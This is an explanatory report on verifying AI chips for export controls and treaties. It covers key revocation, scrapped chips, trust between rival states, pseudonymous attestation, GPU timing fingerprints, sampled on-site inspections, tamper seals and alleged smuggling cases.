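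Revoking the certificate of a copied key can harm an honest owner. The original and the copy produce equally valid signatures, so revocation makes both fail. The owner's GPU still works, but it no longer passes remote checks. If it must pass them to operate, the owner loses the use of a $30,000 chip. A saboteur could exploit this by copying a competitor's keys, using them to answer remote checks from Moscow, and waiting for the regulator to revoke them.

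A fairer procedure would mark the identity as disputed, give the owner a deadline, and send someone to inspect the chip. NVIDIA (2023) has a web page for reporting compromised keys, but there is no common rule for what should happen after a report. The Open Compute Project leaves revocation out of its specification for issuing device identities.

Some chips could get a new identity after an inspection. With Caliptra, the owner could change the LDevID key by burning new random bits into the chip. The registry would have to store the new public key directly, because the thief also has the IDevID key that normally signs its certificate. Caliptra's reference design has four eight-byte slots for these bits, so the owner can do this only a limited number of times.

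### Repaired, scrapped and lost chips

Registries also have to account for broken hardware. Replacing a fan or a damaged board doesn't change the processor's key, but when the manufacturer replaces the whole GPU, the registry has to close the old entry and open a new one. If the old entry stays open, a technician who repairs the dead GPU has a chip with a valid identity and no assigned owner.

In Caliptra, a chip that the manufacturer opens for full fault analysis permanently leaves the active fleet. Any chip can enter a permanent "Scrap" state, which erases the secrets in its fuses. CHIPS Alliance requires no password for this, so an owner can discard a chip without worrying that somebody will extract its key.

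Erasing a chip's identity doesn't necessarily stop it from computing. Unless the designer also prevents scrapped chips from starting, a smuggler could record 1,000 GPUs as scrapped, erase the keys in their fuses, and sell them to a buyer who doesn't care about attestation. The registry would show 1,000 properly retired identities. A remote verifier can't confirm the erasure, because a chip that has erased its key can't sign a statement saying so.

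Someone therefore has to receive the failed chips. The manufacturer could require owners to return them, then read each chip's ECID and crush the chip before closing its registry entry. Owners can't return chips that are lost or destroyed in a fire. Shavit proposes that the verifier or the international consortium investigate if one owner loses a large number of chips or has them destroyed beyond recognition. An owner of 100,000 GPUs who normally retires 3,000 a year could probably hide the sale of a few dozen among those retirements, but not the sale of 5,000.

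### When the verifier is a rival state

The discussion so far assumes that the verifier can trust the manufacturer. A Chinese inspectorate checking NVIDIA chips in Texas could not trust NVIDIA, because the US government might have a reason and the legal power to make the company certify chips that don't exist or keep copies of private keys.

*ZTEE*, from Flashbots, which researches blockchain infrastructure, describes the same difficulty from the user's side. The user has to assume that the attestation service won't issue false certificates, that nobody in the supply chain has a copy of the hardware key, and that the designer and factory haven't hidden extra circuits in the chip to leak the key.

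Only some of NVIDIA's current products let another party share control of certification. The separate security chips that NVIDIA calls external roots of trust have certificates that lead to an NVIDIA root, and NVIDIA doesn't support alternatives (NVIDIA, 2026). On BlueField-3, NVIDIA's processor for network cards, customers can add their own certificate chains in extra slots, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Caliptra similarly keeps the vendor's identity in one fixed slot, but CHIPS Alliance says it lets other parties certify further key pairs.

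With extra certificate slots, both states in a treaty could certify each chip when it arrived at a declared site. NVIDIA couldn't add phantom chips to the count alone, because each chip would also need a signature from the rival state's inspectors. But the second certificate wouldn't show that the private key is unique or that the chip has no hidden circuits.

Flashbots suggests that a chip could generate its key on delivery to the operator, so that people who handled the chip earlier would have less opportunity to copy the key. Under a treaty, inspectors from both sides could be present when the chip generates its key.

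Hidden circuits are a harder problem. Shavit recommends open-source roots of trust, whose designs a suspicious state can examine for backdoors. But the factory might not follow the open design, so inspectors would have to compare finished chips with the published layout. Flashbots notes that this becomes harder as features shrink. Factories also keep much of the necessary layout information secret.

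A rival state may still accept some of this risk. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that well-resourced states will try to cheat, and treat physical access as a substitute for technical mechanisms that aren't ready. If inspectors can visit a site, they don't have to rely only on the manufacturer's certificate as evidence that a chip is there.

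### The dispute over backdoors

China worries that American chips on its territory could give the United States access to secure systems. In December 2025, TRT World reported that China's top cybersecurity regulator had questioned NVIDIA over whether location features could act as backdoors for such access. NVIDIA firmly denied it. That week, President Trump had said he would allow exports of the H200 to China, and analysts doubted that Chinese authorities would let companies buy it.

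The regulator has grounds for asking, because NVIDIA's GPUs run firmware that outsiders can't fully inspect, the company has to obey US law, and the first version of the Chip Security Act required the government to study kill switches. NVIDIA can reply that customers install the tracking software themselves, and that a discovered backdoor would ruin its business far beyond China. Security specialists told reporters that engineers can build location checks without compromising a chip's integrity or its users' confidentiality. TRT World's account includes no demonstration of a backdoor, but outsiders can't verify NVIDIA's denial either.

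The two sides are partly talking about different keys. A chip proves its identity by signing with its own private key. It uses that key only to sign, so the key gives outsiders no way to stop the chip or read its memory. Remote control requires the chip to have a public key and obey commands signed with the matching private key, which is held elsewhere.

NVIDIA's GPUs do have something like the second arrangement, because they run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. This keeps out malicious firmware, but it also means NVIDIA alone decides what the firmware does. A Chinese company can limit the risk by disconnecting its data centre from the internet and refusing updates. Much of the firmware comes bundled with NVIDIA's drivers, so NVIDIA can't replace it unless somebody installs a new version. But disconnecting the data centre doesn't rule out hidden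 behaviour in the firmware already installed.

An identity key can also help control a chip. If the chip works only while it passes remote checks, whoever can revoke its certificate can turn it off. China's concern would then be justified even if the key itself only produced signatures.

### What a permanent identity gives away

A permanent identity also creates a privacy problem for customers who have nothing to hide from export regulators. Suppose a drug company rents the same GPUs for two confidential projects, each with a different partner, and sends each partner an attestation. If the partners compare certificates, they can see that the same chips did both jobs. A competitor with enough certificates could estimate the size of a company's cluster and notice when it bought more chips.

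A verifier that asks NVIDIA whether a certificate has been revoked also reveals to NVIDIA which chip it is checking and when. Downloading a complete list of revoked certificates would avoid this.

Phone makers guard against tracking by putting the same attestation key in a large batch of phones. As Richardson explains, the key can show a phone's model without showing which phone it is. An AI-chip registry can't use this method because it has to tell chips apart.

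*Pseudonymous attestation* is a better fit. In the simplest version, a trusted authority checks the chip's permanent certificate and issues temporary ones under different names. This prevents outsiders, but not the authority, from linking the names.

A more elaborate method, direct anonymous attestation, removes the need for that authority. The chip has a certified secret *f*, and the verifier chooses a label *b*. The chip calculates a pseudonym

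*N* = H(*b*)^*f*,

using a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can practically work out *f* from *N*. It also proves that the manufacturer certified *f*, without revealing which certificate it has. The same chip always gives the same pseudonym for the same label, but pseudonyms for different labels look unrelated.

Treaty inspectors could use one label for an entire annual count. A chip presented at two sites would give the same pseudonym both times, so the inspectors would notice the double counting without learning the chip's permanent identity. If they used a new label the next year, they couldn't follow individual chips from one count to the next.

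Revocation becomes harder. Verifiers can calculate a stolen *f*'s pseudonym for any label and reject it, but only if *f* becomes public. While the thief keeps it secret, verifiers can block a suspicious pseudonym under one label but won't recognise the same key under another.

An agency enforcing export controls has to trace a seized chip to its buyer, and pseudonyms hide that link. The registry could keep each chip's permanent identity for that purpose while cloud customers and their partners see only pseudonyms. The cloud company would still have records of which customer used which chip, and a government could order it to hand them over.

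## Identifying a chip by measuring its hardware

The remote checks described so far fail if somebody extracts the chip's private key. Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by small differences in how it runs, without a key. If that works, the claim that remote checks need a private key is wrong.

GPUs of the same model differ slightly when they are made. Some transistors switch a little faster than others, and manufacturers turn off faulty parts, which are in different places on different dies. NVIDIA's H200 data-centre GPU has 132 working streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks that do the computing, on a die with room for 144. Software can measure how these differences affect timing, and the verifier receives the measurements. A PUF instead uses similar differences to rebuild a key inside the chip.

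### From tracking browsers to checking chips

Most early research on GPU fingerprints was about privacy, because a website that recognises a visitor's GPU can track the visitor without cookies. *Hardware Fingerprinting Using HTML5* (2015) describes an attempt to compare the speed of a GPU's clock with that of the CPU's. Web pages can't read the GPU's clock, so the researchers counted how many frames the GPU drew. But the count depends largely on the clock frequency and the number of cores, which are much the same for every chip of a model. The browser and driver also affect the count.

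*DRAWNAPART* (2022) describes a way to measure individual parts of a GPU. A web page has the GPU draw several points at once, giving one part a slow calculation and the others trivial ones. The drawing finishes only when that part does, so the total time shows how fast it runs. Repeating this for other parts builds a profile of the GPU.

Three years later, Laor and Oren, in *Poster: LockedApart* (2025), replaced the drawing with a race between threads, which are copies of a small program running in parallel. The threads compete for a lock that only one can hold at a time, and the order in which they get it becomes the fingerprint. They tested this on six identical computers with NVIDIA GTX 1650 GPUs and four identical Samsung phones. The race was 16 times faster than the drawing method on the computers and 310 times faster on the phones, and up to 1.8 times as accurate. Their accuracy chart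 only goes up to about 60%, compared with 17% for guessing among six computers. That is enough to threaten privacy, but too unreliable for a regulator to accuse a company of smuggling.

Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) used a similar race in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* and picked the right device from a pool of 500 in 70% of cases. Accuracy stayed stable under various device conditions across more than 2 million fingerprints. If the pool contained many GPU models, as a random sample of web users' devices would, part of the task was telling models apart, which is easier than telling apart chips of the same model.

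### Registration and verification

Tee and Happel's scheme has two phases. Before a chip is sold, the verifier or someone it trusts runs the fingerprinting program on it and records the results. After the sale, the verifier's server periodically requests a new run of the program, times the reply, and compares the new result with the record.

A holder could replay a single recorded fingerprint as easily as a serial number, so the program needs an input, called a *seed*, that changes the correct answer. During registration, the verifier picks many random seeds and records each chip's fingerprint for every one. Each later check uses one of these seeds that the verifier has not used in an earlier check.

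The holder also mustn't be able to try every possible seed in advance. Tee and Happel's program takes 2.9 seconds per run, so running it on every 32-bit seed would take one GPU almost 400 years.

The program has to meet four requirements:

- Repeatable: the same chip gives nearly the same answer to the same seed every time.
- Distinct: different chips give clearly different answers.
- Steady in running time: otherwise the holder can hide a relay's extra travel time in the variation.
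- Impossible to simulate quickly: nobody can work out the answer in time without the chip, even with the program and other chips' answers to the same seed.

Tee and Happel also want the program to work without changes to the factory process or special measuring equipment.

### A race on 24 GPUs

Their program builds on Hohentanner and colleagues' race and runs on all of a GPU's SMs at once, in many rounds. In each round, the seed determines which thread on each SM takes part and how long it waits before adding 1 to a shared counter. The hardware processes these additions one at a time, and each thread records the number it finds in the counter, so a thread that arrives early gets a low number. The fingerprint consists of the recorded numbers from all the SMs, joined together.

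To compare two fingerprints, Tee and Happel add up the differences between corresponding numbers. If a chip's registered fingerprint is (3, 0, 2, 1), a new answer of (3, 1, 2, 0) has a distance of 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. An answer of (0, 3, 1, 2) has a distance of 8 and probably comes from another chip. Real fingerprints are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same and needs no machine learning.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through vast.ai, a cloud marketplace. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the registration record and the other two as later checks. The published results combine the possible ways of dividing the runs. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. When they used two runs and kept the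 better match, accuracy rose to 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints. An old fingerprint therefore won't pass as the answer to a new seed, but the test doesn't show that the new answer is hard to calculate.

### From 24 chips to 100,000

The confidence intervals are about what 480 independent single checks and 240 independent pairs would give. But all the checks used the same 24 chips, so the intervals are a better guide to how the test would work if repeated on those chips than to how it would work on others.

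A fleet of 100,000 chips contains about 5 billion pairs, against 276 in the experiment. Even if all 276 pairs could be told apart, about 1% of pairs in the larger fleet could still be too similar to distinguish. Each chip would then be confusable with about 1,000 others. Using more seeds would help, provided that chips with similar answers to one seed don't also have similar answers to the next. Tee and Happel expect that a larger fleet would need more fingerprints in both phases.

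A verifier usually knows which chip should be answering, so it only has to compare the answer with that chip's record, but it needs a cut-off for how different the two can be. The experiment didn't need one because the right GPU was always on the list and the program only had to find the closest match. The same program would also match an unregistered decoy to a GPU on the list. Fingerprints from the same GPU sometimes varied a lot, so a cut-off strict enough to reject decoys would also reject some genuine chips.

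The experiment also did not test whether a fingerprint survives years of heavy use, a change of temperature, transport or a restart. Tee and Happel suggest taking measurements under a range of conditions or correcting for predictable changes. Moving GPUs between servers would also help, because the servers might cause some of the difference between two fingerprints.

### Deliberate imitation

Engineers have been wrong before about how hard it is to imitate a chip. An *arbiter PUF* sends two signals through a row of switches, set by the bits of the challenge, and outputs a 0 or 1 depending on which signal arrives first. The delays along each path simply add up, so with 64 switches, an attacker who estimates about 65 numbers can predict nearly every answer, even though there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible challenges, too many for anyone to record all the answers.

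In *Modeling attacks on physical unclonable functions*, Rührmair and colleagues (2010) used machine learning to break standard arbiter PUFs of any size and several more complicated designs up to a certain size. A follow-up, *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, notes that anyone can copy the resulting program and use it to impersonate the device.

The race on a GPU could have the same weakness. Anyone with the program and the seed can calculate which threads will take part and how long they will wait. If the rest of the result depends mostly on how long each SM takes to reach the counter, someone with a few hundred measured delays might be able to imitate a chip closely enough to pass the verifier's cut-off. The holder could measure the chip as often as necessary before selling it.

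Tee and Happel don't claim to have ruled this out. NVIDIA keeps the details of its GPUs secret, so they developed the program by trial and error. They think establishing its security would take several rounds of attacks and improvements. They also suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that a holder who has learned to imitate the known ones could still be tested with an unfamiliar one. However, the verifier has to run each reserve program on every chip during registration, and the holder can study a program after its first use.

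### What a slow test can hide

A holder can relay a fingerprint as easily as a signature, and again only the extra travel time reveals the relay. But the reply takes 2.9 seconds, which is long for a check that depends on differences of milliseconds.

Suppose the running time varies by 1%, or 29 ms. The signal has to travel both ways, so the variation can hide

(29 ms / 2) × 200 km per ms = 2,900 km

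of fibre. Shenzhen is about 2,400 km from Penang in a straight line. The 1% is only an illustration, because Tee and Happel don't report how much the running time varied. To keep the hidden distance below 100 km, the variation would have to stay below 1 ms, or about 0.03%.

A holder who cheats can also make the program run faster. If overclocking (running the chip above its normal speed) cut the run time by 5%, the holder would gain 145 ms, enough to hide 14,500 km. A shorter program would be much better for timing, because a 1% variation in a 30 ms run hides only 30 km. But a shorter run also collects fewer numbers, and Tee and Happel haven't shown that fewer numbers would be enough to identify a chip.

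### Topology certificates

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026) describes a related method for customers who rent GPUs. The customer wants to know whether the provider has supplied the promised chip in the promised place, and whether the provider later swaps it. The customer can run programs on the GPU but can't read its serial number or get a signed statement from it.

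Alpay and Alpay's program measures how long each SM takes to read from different parts of the GPU's memory. The SMs take turns so that they don't slow each other down. The resulting table of delays is a rough map of the GPU, since an SM usually takes longer to reach distant memory. The program summarises the table and hashes the summary together with its own code, its settings and some network measurements. The hashes make up a small certificate that somebody without a GPU can check against the summary.

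The map was very stable. Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, at full load for six hours and measured it about once a minute. The delay for a typical SM varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay.

Alpay and Alpay then compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000 and matched every SM's measurements to the right GPU. But the RTX 5090 has 170 SMs and the RTX PRO 6000 has 188, so counting the SMs would have been enough to tell them apart. They acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for the claim that the method can distinguish GPUs of the same model.

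Measurements from 169 public stations in known places placed a server containing a B200, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, within 44 km of its stated data centre and ruled out 11 false locations. With fewer suitable stations for another server, in Sofia, the measurements ruled out 9 of 11 false locations but couldn't exclude Reykjavik.

Alpay and Alpay argue that the map closes the gap left by relays, because a nearby decoy wouldn't have the enrolled GPU's map. An honest measurement would expose the decoy, but a dishonest host could send a saved copy of the real map. The design has no seed that changes the correct answer, and the hashes involve no secret, so the host can calculate them for any numbers. The station's timing signals also go to the server's network port, not the GPU. The certificate therefore works best with hosts that Alpay and Alpay call cooperative, and they accept that attestation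 with a manufacturer's key is stronger where available.

### A chip's type and its identity

The same measurements are better evidence of a chip's type. On an older V100, all the SMs had similar access to memory. On an H200, they split into two groups of 66, and reaching the other group's memory took 31 extra cycles. On a B200, which has two dies in one package, they split into two groups of 74, and crossing between dies added 30 cycles. A provider who substituted a V100 for a B200 would have to fake this pattern as well as the name.

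Speed and memory tests work in a similar way. A verifier could set a deadline for a job that needs 130 GB of fast memory. An H200 has 141 GB and could do it, while an H100 with 80 GB would have to keep fetching data from slower memory. The test would expose a dead board or a cheap decoy, but any other H200 would pass, and so might a newer chip.

| Measurement | Tells models apart | Tells chips of one model apart |
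|---|---|---|
| Number of frames drawn | Partly | Not shown |
| Job with a memory requirement and a deadline | Often | No |
| Pattern of memory delays | Yes, for the V100, H200 and B200 | No |
| Detailed map of each SM's delays | Yes, for two Blackwell products | Not tested |
| Race for a lock | Not tested | Partly, among six computers and among four phones |
| Seeded race to a counter | Not tested | Yes, among 24 H200s |

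Type tests can still help count chips. If a site claims to have 1,000 H200s, a verifier can give all of them a demanding job at the same moment, with a deadline too short for one GPU to do the work of two. A site with 900 GPUs and 100 empty housings would miss the deadline unless it rented the missing capacity elsewhere.

### A list that has to stay secret

Replacing private keys with fingerprints moves part of the secret to the verifier. Unlike a public key, the verifier's list of unused seeds and correct answers has to stay secret, because anyone who stole it could use a desktop computer to impersonate every chip on the list.

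Even the seeds alone would let a holder who still had the chip prepare answers to future checks. Daily checks over five years need 1,825 seeds, and the chip could answer them all in about an hour and a half before the holder sold it.

The list also takes a long time to make. With eight registration runs per seed, as in Tee and Happel's experiment, registering 1,825 seeds would take nearly 12 hours for each new chip. Registering enough seeds for hourly checks would take nearly 12 days per chip. Once the seeds run out, somebody has to register the chip again.

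*SIMPL Systems* (Rührmair, 2009) proposed a theoretical way to avoid the secret list. Each device would come with a public description that lets anyone calculate its answers, but only more slowly than the device produces them. The verifier would accept an answer only if it arrived quickly enough. Nobody has shown that an AI chip can work this way, and the holder of an AI data centre could use its unusual amount of computing power to speed up the calculation.

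On current evidence, fingerprints can't replace private keys in checks on a dishonest holder, but they could make a stolen key less useful. Suppose the Penang company has copied its chips' keys to a mini-PC and sold the chips. The mini-PC can sign every nonce, but when the verifier also asks for a fingerprint, it has to forward the seed to the chip in Shenzhen, unless somebody has learned to imitate that chip. The variation in running time may hide the relay, but the buyer still has to keep every chip connected and interrupt its work whenever the verifier asks, which a smuggler who sells to strangers and disappears can't arrange.

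A failed fingerprint check should lead to another check with a new seed before anyone accuses the holder. If accuracy were 98.5%, the lower end of Tee and Happel's interval for two runs, checking each GPU in a fleet of 10,000 once a day would produce about 150 wrong results a day. Several failures in a row from the same chip would be a better reason to send an inspector.

Fingerprints could be most useful for GPUs already in data centres, such as the H100s for which NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence provides no signed evidence. The fingerprinting program is only software, so those GPUs could probably run a version of it. But they left the factory without a registered fingerprint, so someone the verifier trusts would have to take the first measurements on site.

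## What physical inspection can establish without a key

A physical inspection requires the holder to produce an object for every chip it reports, whereas anyone can send a regulator 1,000 serial numbers without having the chips. An empty housing is a cheap fake, but an inspector can detect it by switching it on. A board that performs like an H200 costs about as much as an H200, because only another high-end AI chip performs like one.

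A plain number can therefore be enough when inspectors can see the object it identifies. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia gave each of their long-range missiles and heavy bombers a unique but ordinary code, and each side could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Copying a code was easy, but it didn't give a country another missile to show inspectors. AI chips are harder to check this way because a GPU module fits in a rucksack and looks just like thousands of others.

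### An inspection, step by step

Take a data centre in Johor that has declared 10,000 AI chips in 1,250 servers, with eight chips in each. A thorough inspection without keys could go like this:

1. The inspectors arrive with the registry's list of chips and stop anything from entering or leaving the building.
2. They count every server, including those in boxes and in the repair room.
3. They pick servers at random from the list and go to each one.
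4. They compare the serial numbers on the server and its boards with the registry.
5. They take one GPU out of each chosen server, put it into a test server they have brought with them, and read its ECID, the number burned into the silicon.
6. They run a short job that needs the memory and speed of the declared model.
7. They put the GPU back, seal the server and photograph the seal.

Shavit proposed a similar visit. The inspector first confirms the chip's serial number, which shows that the holder hasn't secretly resold it, then reads a log of the chip's activity and looks for signs of tampering. Most attacks on a chip's hardware leave damage that is very hard to hide from a later examination, so an inspector can look for evidence that somebody has tried to extract a key, which a remote verifier can't do.

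The inspection can take place outside the data center. Shavit suggests that a holder worried about its secrets could remove the storage drives from the chosen servers and send the servers to a neutral site. The inspectors would have to travel with them or seal the crates, because otherwise somebody could swap a server on the way.

### How many chips to check

Checking all 10,000 chips like this would take months, so inspectors would check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips are missing or false, the chance of finding at least one of them in *n* random checks is

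1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 5% are missing or false, 59 checks give 1 − 0.95^59, or just over 95%.

The size of the site hardly affects this result, and 59 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. But 5% of 100,000 is 5,000 chips, enough for a large secret cluster, so inspectors at a bigger site need to be able to detect a smaller fraction:

| Share missing or false | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Missing or false chips at a site of 100,000 |
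|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |

These numbers are too optimistic if false chips come in groups. A holder who replaces a whole server with a replica makes eight chips false at once. If 5% of the servers are replicas, an inspector who saves time by checking all eight chips in each of eight servers checks 64 chips but has only a 34% chance (1 − 0.95^8) of finding a replica. Checking one chip in each of 59 servers is much better.

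Inspectors may also fail to recognise a false chip. If they miss half of the false chips they check, they need 119 checks instead of 59. If they accept repair as an excuse for a missing server, the holder could give that excuse for every missing server. They should count an unavailable chip as missing until the holder produces it.

The holder must not be able to predict which chips will be sampled, and in a treaty each side may suspect the other of rigging the selection. To prevent this, each side can secretly choose a long random number and give the other side a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them to select the chips. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, because the hash would no longer match.

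### Shavit's estimate

In 2023, Shavit calculated that a worldwide agreement on AI training would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year, which would take 232 inspectors if each handled 1,000 a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

The estimate assumes 10 million AI chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. The inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. About once every ten days, each chip logs evidence of what it is training.

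Shavit's inspectors are looking for signs of a training run, so the estimate doesn't apply directly to counting chips. But it does show that the number of inspections rises in proportion to the number of chips and their speed, and falls in proportion to the size of the run.

Ten million chips no longer looks like a high figure, though it was more than five times the world's stock in 2022. In October 2025, Jensen Huang said NVIDIA expected to have shipped 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026. He counted the two dies in each package separately, so the total is about 10 million processors from one company in roughly two years. With 20 million chips of the speed Shavit assumed, the estimate doubles to 464,000 inspections and 464 inspectors. An agreement covering only runs of 10²⁶ operations would need a tenth as many.

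At 1,000 chips a year, each inspector would check about four every working day. An inspector at a site with 10,000 chips could check more than that, but four a day may be too many for one who has to fly between small sites and remove each GPU from its server.

### Replicas in a warehouse

The best-documented allegations of fooling inspectors come from the March 2026 indictment over servers sent to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas for an audit by the servers' American manufacturer in August 2025, after the real servers had left for China. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a later Commerce Department inspection. No court has yet upheld these accusations, and the manufacturer's co-founder, one of the three people charged, has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026).

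The auditor in August may never have seen the replicas in person. TechRadar reported that, according to the indictment, the auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment paid for by the company being audited, while one of the defendants sent photos and videos of the replicas and their false labels. Nonpro Archive reports that another defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the customer had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

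An auditor who relies on photographs is doing a remote check without a nonce, so the pictures could show any servers, in any building, on any date. Sending two people, chosen shortly before the visit from an organisation that doesn't sell the servers, would make this deception much harder.

Even in the room, inspectors who look only at boxes and labels could mistake a replica for the real hardware. Running a program on it would expose a replica that doesn't work. The IAEA has a comparable test for spent nuclear fuel, which makes the water in a storage pool glow faintly blue. Inspectors look for the glow through a special viewing device, because a dummy fuel assembly could have the right shape and serial number but wouldn't produce the glow.

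Legitimate customers do leave servers in boxes for months, so inspectors may need to test chips in a warehouse. This is awkward because a server with eight GPUs can draw about 10 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary socket supplies. Inspectors could take a random sample to a nearby data centre, or test one GPU at a time at low power. Reading an ECID takes very little electricity, but the chip must be physically present.

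### Labels that hide a chip

A false label can also make a real chip look like something else. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a November 2025 sworn statement by a Commerce Department agent, describes people at a New Jersey warehouse replacing the labels on NVIDIA GPUs with ones for "SANDKYAN", which investigators believed was a fake company. Export papers allegedly listed the GPUs as "adapters" or "contactor controllers".

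After the government detained the GPUs, the alleged smugglers waiting for them allegedly thought an undercover agent had stolen them, and one offered $1 million for their release. But they insisted on sending six inspectors of their own first, apparently because they weren't willing to pay based on the boxes' labels alone.

Officials can often catch this kind of relabelling without a private key by opening the box, because a board with eight large GPUs is easy to tell from an adapter. If they are unsure, they can read the manufacturer and part number from the chip's test port, regardless of the label. But they have to open the right box, and a shipping port handles far more boxes than they can open.

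### Whose equipment reads the number

If the inspectors in Johor find 10,000 working GPUs but read their identifiers from the holder's own screens, the identifiers are no better evidence than a list the holder could have emailed.

Inspectors should therefore put each sampled GPU into their own test server. The holder may object that the server could steal an AI model or plant malicious software. Removing the GPU helps with the first worry, because its main memory loses its contents without power. For the second, the inspectors can bring two identical test servers. The holder chooses one to take apart, and the inspectors use the other.

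The holder could still have altered the GPU module, for example by hiding a microcontroller behind the test pins. Inspectors can X-ray a few modules and compare them with a reference sample from the manufacturer. A fake part would then have to work properly, report the right number and look right on an X-ray. To hide 500 chips, the holder would have to make 500 such parts.

### One chip at two sites

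Suppose the holder has declared 10,000 chips in Johor and another 10,000 in Penang, but owns only 19,500, all of them real and working. The inspectors count 10,000 in Johor on Monday. That night, the holder drives 500 of them about 700 km to Penang, and on Wednesday the inspectors count 10,000 there too.

Comparing small samples from two sites is unlikely to reveal that some chips were shown at both. If each site presents 10,000 chips, 500 of which are shown at both sites, and inspectors record 59 random identifiers at each, the chance that the same chip appears in both samples is about 500 × (59 / 10,000)², or less than 2%.

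A registry that assigns each ECID to one site does much better. The 500 chips from Johor have ECIDs that aren't registered to Penang, so they are as easy to find as missing chips. 59 checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. But the registry has to be up to date, or the holder can blame the mismatch on a late entry.

Simultaneous visits work even if the inspectors only count. If there aren't enough inspectors for two teams, one team can seal the servers in Johor, do the count in Penang, and then return to Johor to check whether the seals are intact.

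### Seals that are hard to replace

A *tag* identifies an object, and a *seal* shows whether someone has opened it. A seal also needs its own identity, or someone could break it and replace it with an identical one.

The IAEA has long used a small metal seal that closes over the ends of a wire loop. Before issuing the seal, the agency makes random marks on the inside and photographs them. An inspector later removes the seal and sends it to headquarters, where staff compare the marks with the photograph. Another type uses a bundle of optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, and light shining through the rest makes a pattern that inspectors can check on the spot with a camera.

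Neither pattern is secret. The holder can study the fibre seal for years, but that doesn't make it easier to cut another bundle in exactly the same way. Secrecy would matter if the holder could answer a check with a copied picture, but the inspector looks at the seal itself.

Data centres could use the same idea cheaply. An inspector could paint glitter varnish over the screws that fasten a GPU to its board and photograph the flakes. Anyone who removed the GPU would have to break the varnish, and to hide the removal they would have to put thousands of flakes back in place.

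The main difficulty with seals is that servers need repairs. If 5% of the 1,250 servers in Johor needed opening each year, inspectors would find about 63 broken seals, and the holder would have an innocent explanation for each one. The holder should therefore have to report every repair and keep the failed part for the next visit. The IAEA often combines seals with cameras, which could show whether a technician replaced a GPU or walked out with one.

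A seal only guards against later tampering, so inspectors have to test the server before they seal it. The seal also has to cover every way into the server. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the hardware that still needs development. Until those are developed, it would be risky to rely on seals against a state that has a year to work on each one in private.

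### What happens between visits

If inspectors come once a year on a known date, a chip removed the day after a visit could be missing for 364 days before they can notice. With daily remote checks, the verifier would know within about a day that the chip had stopped responding, unless somebody had copied its key.

In the 364 days between yearly visits, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than ten times as many as the training run in Shavit's estimate. The next visit could establish that the chips were gone, but only after the model had been trained.

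Unannounced visits make it riskier to remove chips. Suppose inspectors come at random times, four times a year on average, and the holder needs the chips elsewhere for 90 days. The chance that nobody visits during that period is e^(−4 × 90/365), or about 37%. With 12 visits a year it falls to 5%. Inspectors who visit still have to notice that the chips are missing, so the chance of detection also depends on how many chips they sample.

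Notice matters too, because a holder with enough warning can bring the chips back, though this gets harder as the number of chips grows. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 1,250 servers weigh more than 160 tonnes, too much for a single Boeing 747 freighter. With a day's notice, the holder probably couldn't return and reinstall them all. But if the inspectors named in advance the 59 servers they wanted to see, the holder would need to return only those.

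An inspector can't shorten the gap between visits much without being on site almost all the time. An electronic seal could report every day whether anyone had opened the server, but if the report arrives over the internet, the regulator again receives only numbers, which could be faked. The seal would therefore need its own private key, protected against extraction, even if the chip had none.

### NVIDIA's checks on its customers

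NVIDIA already visits some customers to check that its chips are still where the rules allow them to be. When it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds in November 2026, it said it would continue "post-shipment verifications at customer sites" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). NVIDIA did not say in the announcement how often it visits, how it chooses chips, or whether its staff switch them on.

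The Megaspeed case shows how much physical inspection depends on access. Huang told senators that NVIDIA's top lawyer put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after it blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* dates this to June 2025. That November, Huang still said publicly that NVIDIA had found "no diversion" to China. He told the senators that the investigations at the time had not led NVIDIA to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

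In the transcript published by Hendrix, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, and cited reports that some had turned up in Shanghai. NVIDIA says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any. A count is good evidence only for the day it took place and the boxes that somebody opened, so the count could have been honest even if some chips were in Shanghai a month later.

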